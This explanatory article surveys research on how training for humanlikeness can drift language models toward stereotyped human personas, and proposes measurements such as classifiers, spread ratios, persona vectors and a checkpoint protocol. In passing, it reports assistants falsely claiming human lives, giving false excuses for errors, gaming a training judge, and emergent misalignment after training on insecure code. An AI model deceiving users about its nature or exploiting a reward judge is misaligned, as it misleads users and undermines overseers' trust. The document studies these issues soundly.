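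Other evidence on narrowing is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA produced answers that all had the same meaning. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so some of that agreement may be desirable. Another study it cites traced a model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, which suggests that repetitive examples can also narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that further fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

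Much of the lost variety also seems recoverable with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of just one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. When models played people deciding how much to donate to charity, the amounts came closer to those real people gave, and the simulated donors more often resisted or changed their minds.

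### Characters set by a prompt and characters trained in

If a model can still write in many ways after training, its usual persona may be one character among many that it can play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what all kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Later training selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. The paper argues that one can predict much of an AI assistant's behaviour by asking what this character is like.

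On this theory, a training example also provides evidence about the character. If a model learns to insert security flaws into code without being asked, it may start to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. A person who would do the first is more likely to do the second. The wider change does not appear when users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

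Jones and Bergen's prompt instructs the model to adopt a persona, so the model's slang reveals little about what the Assistant is like otherwise. If a developer rewarded the same replies without any such instructions, the theory predicts that the Assistant itself would become more like the young introvert in the prompt. It might also pick up traits that nobody rewarded, such as knowing less about medicine. A developer who needs humanlike replies for one purpose could perhaps prevent this by including the persona instructions in every training example, but the evidence for that method comes from training on insecure code and similar cases.

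Prompts and training appear to work partly through the same mechanisms, since both can shift the same internal representations of character traits, but their effects can differ in size. The 2025 version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, also tested a prompt asking for warmth on two of the original models. The prompt made the models less accurate, though less so than training did and less consistently across tests. When users stated false beliefs, the prompt still increased errors by as much as 14 percentage points for one model and 12 for the other.

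Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and are unsure how complete their theory is. Models sometimes make mistakes that no human character would, such as contradicting themselves twice about whether 3 + 5 is 8. The researchers attribute such mistakes to the model failing to play a consistent character, an explanation that makes the theory harder to disprove. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive training could make future assistants less like the characters learned in pretraining.

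### Claims to a human life

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human even though nobody appears to have rewarded them for it. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person and was wearing a blazer and tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Once a model has made such a claim, it may add plausible details. In one case, o3 explained a mistake by saying it had copied a number by hand from the screen. In a milder example, Claude explained people's taste for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

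The theory explains these claims as leftovers from pretraining data, in which most of the characters are people. Anthropic goes further, describing human-like behaviour as the default and saying it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked this behaviour. If that is right, preference training only has to leave a human persona in place, or reward the parts of it that people like, rather than create one.

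Developers then have to decide how much of it to remove. For emotions, Marks and colleagues describe several options. A developer could train an assistant to say that it has none, train it to express whichever emotions users like best, interfere as little as possible, or give it a standard answer about the uncertainty over whether it has emotions. They think it is unclear which is best. Training for the emotions users like best is closest to ordinary preference training. Training an assistant to deny having emotions may also cause trouble, because the model might treat the Assistant as a character that is hiding its feelings.

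They apply the same reasoning to honesty. An assistant that must keep its instructions secret could say that it has no instructions, or that it cannot discuss them. Both answers keep the secret, but rewarding the false one may teach the model that the Assistant is willing to lie. Rewarding an invented biography could have the same effect. When Çalık and Akkus rewarded advice attributed to a nonexistent grandmother, a model could have learned that the Assistant has a grandmother, or that it makes things up to seem friendly. The second lesson would be worse, because it could spread to subjects other than families.

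Developers have stated some of what they want instead. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Anthropic says it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, and its constitution sets out the character it wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, since few human or fictional characters are comfortable without a lasting memory or are unsure about their own nature.

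Such a document can also supply the preferences used in training. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes Anthropic's original 2022 method, in which a model used a list of written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and to choose between answers in place of human raters. Truthfulness was one of the principles. A developer using this method can reward an honest account of being an AI even if many users would prefer the grandmother.

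Companion products may have less reason to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues note that services such as Replika and Character.ai design their models for friendship and romantic intimacy. The five preference collections came mostly from general-purpose uses. Cheng and colleagues warn that preferences vary with context, and cite work in which people favoured more empathetic language for emotional support. Someone looking for a companion may like a chatbot that invents a childhood for itself, though this would annoy someone asking for help with code.

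### Which persona each signal favours

When a user asks an assistant how old it is, the highest-scoring answer depends on what the training rewards. A judge of humanlikeness would favour a casual "19, you?" over an honest answer, which reveals that the writer is an AI. Training on such judgments directly rewards a model for inventing an age, and then a life story to match.

Side-by-side preferences reward a model much less for performing a persona than training to be judged human does. The user who was offered a chatbot claiming to be 30 years old chose the one that admitted to being an AI, and the larger collections of preferences slightly favour a direct, impersonal assistant. Votes on Chatbot Arena favoured a chattier version of that assistant, with longer answers and emoticons. Typicality bias makes both versions more uniform because it favours the style already familiar for each kind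 of question.

Users rating their own conversations seem more likely to favour a model that acts like a supportive friend, as GPT-4o briefly did. Such a model need not claim to be human, and its main fault is that it agrees too readily. When a developer writes the training examples or principles, the character can be warm, cold or scrupulously honest about being a machine, although the training may also produce unintended traits, as training for warmth produced errors.

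Ordinary preference training is therefore most likely to produce a performed human persona where customers are paying to feel that they are talking to a person. A company could test this before training by showing its users pairs of equally warm replies, only one of which includes details of an invented life. If users prefer that reply, training on their preferences will reward much the same thing as training on a Turing test judge's verdicts.

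## How to measure drift towards a stereotype

A rising win rate can mean a model is becoming more like people, or only that it is getting better at convincing judges. To tell which, a developer needs a second measurement that doesn't rely on anyone's impression. One candidate is statistical separability, which is how accurately a program can distinguish the model's text from people's after training on labelled examples of both.

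### Judged humanlikeness against separability

| | A program can't separate the texts | A program separates the texts easily |
|---|---|---|
| Judges pick the model at least half the time | The model writes much as people do | The model may have learned a stereotype |
| Judges usually pick the person | The program has missed something that judges notice | The model is recognisably a machine |

This table is an untested proposal, although researchers already use both measurements. Ordinary chatbots belong in the bottom right. GPT-4.5 with its persona belongs in the top right, because judges usually picked it as the human, while the detector GPTZero usually identified the real person correctly. GPT-5's answers in the Strange Stories experiment by Zhao and colleagues nearly fit the same cell, since a classifier recognised them far more reliably than people did.

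The two measurements are connected. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper about AI copies of particular people, defines a judge's advantage as

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

A judge who is always wrong therefore has an advantage of 1, the same as a judge who is always right. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with its persona had an advantage of 0.46 because they chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. This overshoot is enough to show that a difference exists between the model and people.

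A win rate of 50% shows much less. In the earlier three-type example, one model reached 50% without ever writing a plain reply. The best possible classifier would quickly detect this model, because it would label 78% of single replies correctly.

Overshoot also doesn't show how the model differs from people. The model may exaggerate a human habit, be too typical, like the artificial faces, or produce nonsense that an AI judge happens to score highly. A result in the top right cell is therefore a reason to check the other measures, which help to identify the cause.

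### Training a classifier to find the difference

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues replaced the human judge with a classifier. They had nine open models answer real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, and mixed these replies with an equal number of real ones. They trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on replies it had not seen.

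Describing the user in the models' prompts made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy, which was at least 85%. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered it by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier. Having each model write 20 replies and keeping the one that another classifier found most human usually lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points. After all these changes, BERT was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

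Most of these models were small, and newer ones may do better. Some of the difference may also come from the set-up, because the researchers asked the models for one-sentence replies and the real users had no such instruction. But the results show why it helps to look at individual features as well as overall accuracy. Hashtags and emojis were at first among the best clues on X. After the improvements, average word length became the best clue on all three platforms, so a developer who had tracked only hashtags and emojis would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

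Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between sounding human and keeping the meaning. They measured meaning by comparing each reply with what the real user had written, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table gives the median similarity.

| How the researchers chose the reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, description of the user only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Most human-sounding of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
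| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The evidence from Pagan and colleagues suggests that sounding human and matching the meaning of the real user's reply are mostly unrelated goals, although they conclude that the two compete. The most human-sounding reply was also the closest in meaning 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. If the goals competed, the two would have matched less often than chance. Picking the most human-sounding reply also barely changed the similarity in meaning, so the small loss of meaning came mainly from the changes to the prompt. A reply that differs from the real user's may still be one that another person would have written. Training a model to sound human won't by itself make it say what people say, so a developer has to measure both.

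A classifier's accuracy can be misleading whether it is low or high. Accuracy no better than chance may mean that the texts are alike or that the classifier is too weak to find the difference. Very high accuracy may come from a trivial difference, such as a different kind of apostrophe.

The machine text used to train the classifier also matters. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* describes a score that compares how probable an answer is under a model fine-tuned on human answers with how probable it is under the original model. This score ranked the human answer above the original model's in almost every pair, even on kinds of text that the fine-tuning had not covered. However, it has the same form as the accurate judge's score in the three-type example, so it also favors caricatures. To detect drift past human writing into caricature, a developer needs a new classifier for each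 version of the model.

### Comparing averages, spread and coverage

A stereotype should move a model's average away from people's and make its outputs too alike. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, measures these two effects separately:

shift = (model's average − people's average) / people's standard deviation

spread ratio = model's standard deviation / people's standard deviation

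The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average. A perfect match has a shift of 0 and a spread ratio of 1.

For slang, the relevant spread is between writers. Suppose 70% of people never use slang, 20% use it in a quarter of their replies and 10% use it in every reply. On average, 15% of their replies are slangy, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Now suppose the model plays many users, whose replies are slangy 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 10 points. The shift is 1.3 and the spread ratio is 0.33, so the model uses too much slang and its slang use varies too little between users. Measuring the spread across single replies would hide the second problem, because the model's replies are split almost evenly between slangy and not slangy, which would make them seem more varied than people's.

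A narrow spread alone is weak evidence of a stereotype, because many models' responses vary less than people's even without training to seem human. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared simulated and real participants in four collections of survey and experimental data. The median ratio of simulated to real spread was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three of them, but 0.99 in the fourth. Stronger evidence would be a model's average moving past the human average during training while its spread stays narrow or shrinks.

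A model's answers can move closer to people's on average and still vary too little. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, giving simulated consumers evidence about real ones moved their averages closer to people's in every set-up, but one model's spread ratio rose only from 0.34 to 0.40 in one format and from 0.35 to 0.49 in another. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* reports a similar result for persona prompts, which changed a model's average style but recovered less of the variation between people. Fine-tuning on human answers recovered more of both the average style and the variation.

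A model can match people's average choice well and still match the spread of their choices poorly. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models repeat an unpublished Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. For the number of packets bought, no model matched the spread of human choices better than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions and always gave the overall human distribution. Some models that did worse than this baseline still matched people's averages well.

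These formulas handle one feature at a time, but a developer can also compare many features together. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in each text, then measured the distance between the human and AI collections:

distance² = average similarity of two human texts + average similarity of two AI texts − 2 × average similarity of a human text and an AI text

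The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. It grows when AI texts differ from human texts and when they are too similar to each other, so it reflects both the shift and the spread.

Nieth and colleagues also measured the distance between separate samples of human text, to find how much distance chance alone would produce. All seven models they tested were further from people than that. The method needs texts of about 400 tokens, much longer than most chat messages, so a developer would have to combine several messages by the same writer.

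Another measure, MAUVE, distinguishes two kinds of failure. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains that a model can leave out things that people write, or write things that people rarely do. This could help to separate a stereotype from an exploit. A model that overuses slang mainly leaves out other human writing, since any one of its slangy replies could come from a person. The "Secular morality" passage that fooled an AI judge is the second kind of failure, because people rarely write anything like it.

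All these comparisons depend on what the developer counts. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare sets of AI outputs, found no agreed way to measure variety in text. One participant described stories that might have many different plots but all be about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Those stories would count as varied if the developer compared their plots, but identical if the developer compared their characters' names.

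### Caricature scores

Some of the earliest work on measuring caricature in language models was about social groups. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as people of different ages, genders, ethnicities and political views. In one example, GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics when asked to comment on them as a "person", but wrote mainly about identity when asked to do so as a nonbinary person.

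They defined caricature by two conditions. The first, individuation, requires a classifier to be able to tell the simulated group member's text from that of an unspecified "person". This is not enough by itself, since real groups may also differ. The second condition is exaggeration. To measure it, they generated some texts with a persona but no topic and others with a topic but no persona. They found the words that distinguished the two sets and used them to define an axis running from topic to persona. If c is the average similarity of a set of texts to this axis, then

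exaggeration = (c(simulation) − c(topic only)) / (c(persona only) − c(topic only))

A score of 0 means the simulation is as focused on the topic as the unspecified person's text, and a score of 1 means it reads as if no topic had been given. In the forum comments, scores were highest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas.

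This method can miss stereotypes. The simulated women scored low, although their comments contained several gender stereotypes. One woman, given no set topic, wrote about how pleased she was with her new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 only with itself, so their scores do not show how the real groups write.

A developer could adapt the idea by asking the original model to write as a typical human and treating the result as its stereotype of people. Models seem to share this stereotype to some extent. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. The models' answers varied less when they had to answer as a "prototypical human" than when the prompt did not say who was answering. The drop was especially large for some questions about mental imagery, inner speech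 and empathy.

The developer could then compare the trained model with both the original model's imitation of a typical human and a sample of real people. Suppose the original model is slangy 2% of the time when it writes as itself and 70% of the time when it writes as a typical human, while real people are slangy 15% of the time. If training for humanlikeness raises the model's rate to 55%, the model has become slangier than real people and is approaching its own stereotype of them. This use of caricature scores is a proposal and would need testing on models whose training data is known.

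### Counting claims to a human life

A performed persona can include an invented life as well as a manner of speaking. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that counts 14 humanlike behaviours. These include claiming to have a body, a personal history or feelings, and trying to build a relationship with the user. In one conversation, a user who felt anxious at parties asked how the AI dealt with uncomfortable situations, and it said it had found deep breaths helpful.

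In this test, one model plays the user and starts from one of 960 prompts, such as a question about the AI's favourite childhood activities. Each conversation lasts five turns. Three models from different companies then label the AI's replies, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two of them find it. The exception is first-person pronouns, which a program counts.

A test of single replies would have missed at least half of the first appearances of nine of the 14 humanlike behaviours, because they came after the opening reply. Once a behaviour had appeared, humanlike behaviours also became more likely in the next reply.

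Ibrahim and colleagues checked their counts against the impressions of 1,101 people, who each talked to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. People rated the version prompted to show many of these behaviours 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness on average, and the version prompted to show few 3.25. The counts therefore predict judged humanlikeness, but they do not measure resemblance to people because the study has no counts for human conversations. All four AI systems it tested validated the user in more than half of their messages, and real people may well do so less often.

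A developer could add the missing comparison by having people answer the same prompts and labelling their replies in the same way. For a simulated user, the target for each behaviour would be the rate at which people show it. For an ordinary assistant, the target for some behaviours, such as mentioning its own childhood, is zero, because any such claim would be made up.

### Directions inside the network

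A developer can also look for a change of character in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent a trait such as sycophancy as a direction in those numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. The model writes some answers that show the trait and others that do not, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

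persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Projecting new activations onto this vector measures how strongly the model is expressing the trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) note in *The Assistant Axis* that persona vectors can detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map many characters. They had three open models answer 240 questions as themselves and as each of 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a teenager or a ghost. They then subtracted the characters' average activations from the default assistant's and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to take on another identity. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its name as Qwen. After a push, it introduced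 itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

Models also moved along the axis without any such push. They stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when simulated users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest message predicted the model's position fairly well. A developer comparing versions of a model therefore has to use the same conversations each time, because the effect of a new topic could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model's character.

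The Assistant Axis is a poor measure of humanlikeness by itself, because a model can move away from the assistant without moving towards people. Ghosts and leviathans lie far from the assistant, as do bohemians and hermits, while human professionals such as consultants lie close to it. When pushed away from the assistant, Gemma 2 27B tended to adopt nonhuman identities. In Qwen and Llama, a second direction separates teenagers and amateurs from swarms and hive minds. Drift towards a slangy 19-year-old might be easier to detect along that direction.

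Movement along the axis may also have little to do with the behaviour that concerns a developer. *Social Priors* (2026) found that four fine-tuned models had all moved away from the original along this axis. Limiting the movement did not affect whether the models endorsed the claims they had learned. In a test of cooperation, it reduced the money transferred only from $5.78 to $5.55 in one model and from $4.01 to $3.29 in another.

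*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts seven trait directions from the model before fine-tuning, then measures the model's position along them at every checkpoint (a saved version of the model). A developer could use this procedure during training and add a direction for human writing, calculated by subtracting the average activations for the original model's replies from those for real people's replies. If later checkpoints went further along this direction than real replies do, they might be exaggerating features of human writing. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the direction could reflect a difference in topic or length unless the two sets of replies were carefully matched.

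### A protocol for a training run

The following protocol, also a proposal, could combine these measures. Before training starts, the developer chooses a human reference sample and records who wrote it, when and in what setting. The developer then splits the sample by writer, so that no one's messages appear in both the classifiers' training and test data. Comparing one half of the human sample with the other shows how much difference to expect by chance.

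At each checkpoint, the model answers the same set of messages. The developer trains a new classifier on the answers, compares the averages and spreads of chosen features, and collects verdicts from the judge used in training and from other judges not used in training, some of whom should be people.

The table shows how this would work in the three-type example. It assumes that five successive checkpoints match the results calculated earlier for a weakening pull towards the original model. The classifier is the best possible one for single replies, with equal numbers from people and the model. The last column gives the model's progress on slang:

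progress = (model's rate − original model's rate) / (people's rate − original model's rate)

Progress is 0 for the original model and 1 when the model matches people. Anything above 1 is past them.

| Checkpoint | Slangy replies | Win rate | Classifier's accuracy | Progress on slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 34% | 64% | 0 |
| Second | 6% | 41% | 57% | 0.3 |
| Third | 15% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
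| Fourth | 55% | 74% | 70% | 4.1 |
| Fifth | 98% | 92% | 91% | 7.4 |

The win rate rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose the fifth checkpoint. The classifier's accuracy falls until the third checkpoint and then rises, which shows that the model has begun to move away from people again. At the fourth checkpoint, the win rate and the classifier's accuracy are both high, and the last column shows that slang is one cause. The share of formal replies has also changed too much. It fell from 58% to 8%, a progress of 1.8, while 30% of people's replies are formal.

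Real training is unlikely to produce such a clean turning point. A model might overshoot on slang while still becoming more human in other ways, so the classifier's overall accuracy could keep falling. The developer therefore has to track individual features as well. Detecting small differences also takes a lot of data. A difference between 15% and 18% would stand out from chance only with about 1,200 replies from people and another 1,200 from the model.

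The classifier must also be given the same amount of text each time. At the fourth checkpoint, it is right about 70% of the time on a single reply. If it is given ten independent replies by the same writer and labels the writer a machine whenever at least four are slangy, it is right about 92% of the time. A developer who switched from single replies to whole conversations could mistake the higher accuracy for a change in the model.

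The reserve judges help identify exploits. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judges' scores stay flat or fall, the model has probably found a weakness in the training judge, as the Echo-N1 chatbot did. But reserve judges may not reveal a stereotype, because they may share it. In the slang example, any judge with the same assumptions about people and machines would also give the fourth checkpoint a 74% win rate. Only a comparison with real human text would show the problem.

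Some evidence supports combining measures that use a judge with measures that don't. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether models changed character during long coding sessions. An AI judge scored their answers, and a separate analysis used only the structure of the text. Both methods identified largely the same answers as having drifted, so the judge's biases alone could not explain the result.

The developer should also run each checkpoint with and without a persona prompt. Suppose the fourth checkpoint is slangy 55% of the time when it plays a student and 2% of the time when it answers an ordinary question. The stereotype then affects only the character, which could still make the model a worse simulated user but would hardly matter to someone asking for help. If the rate in ordinary answers has risen to 20%, the training has changed the assistant itself. The behaviour counts and internal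 directions are most useful for checking ordinary answers, because they can reveal an invented biography even in replies without slang.

### Whose writing counts as human

These measurements depend on the human sample, and no sample is neutral. Californian students, Reddit commenters and Finnish adults write differently, so a model could use more slang than one group and less than another. Asking a model to write as an unspecified "person" doesn't give a neutral baseline either. In their work on caricature, Cheng and colleagues point out that English speakers often treat "person" as if it meant a man, and that models' default perspective tends to be Western, white and masculine.

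A developer can respond by comparing the model with several samples of people and reporting each result. Suppose slang appears in 8% of replies by office workers, 15% by students and 30% by people on a gaming forum. A model that uses slang in 55% of its replies exceeds all three groups, so the choice of group doesn't affect the conclusion. If the gamers' rate were 60%, the model would resemble them in this respect, and the developer would need to check whether it also used slang in conversations where gamers would not. Brunet similarly argues for comparing responses to the same situation, since two people can show the same habit equally often but on different occasions.

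The choice of sample can also change the measured spread. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared how people from several cultures, and models playing them, rated their feelings. People's ratings were usually more varied, but when two models played Mexicans and Chileans, their ratings of friendly feelings were at least as varied as people's. Nieth and colleagues found that which model was most humanlike depended on the kind of text, so they used separate human samples for conversation, news, fiction, instructions and academic writing.

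They also used only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to keep AI writing out of the human samples. That makes sense for grammar, which changes slowly, but slang from 2022 may already be out of date. A newer sample would be better for slang if the developer could make sure that people wrote it without AI, for example by watching them write.

Averages can also hide which people a model no longer resembles. By the fourth checkpoint in the slang example, the model writes far fewer formal replies than people do. If most of the formal replies in the human sample come from people writing in a second language, the model now writes much less like them. They may also be the people whom judges already mistake for machines.
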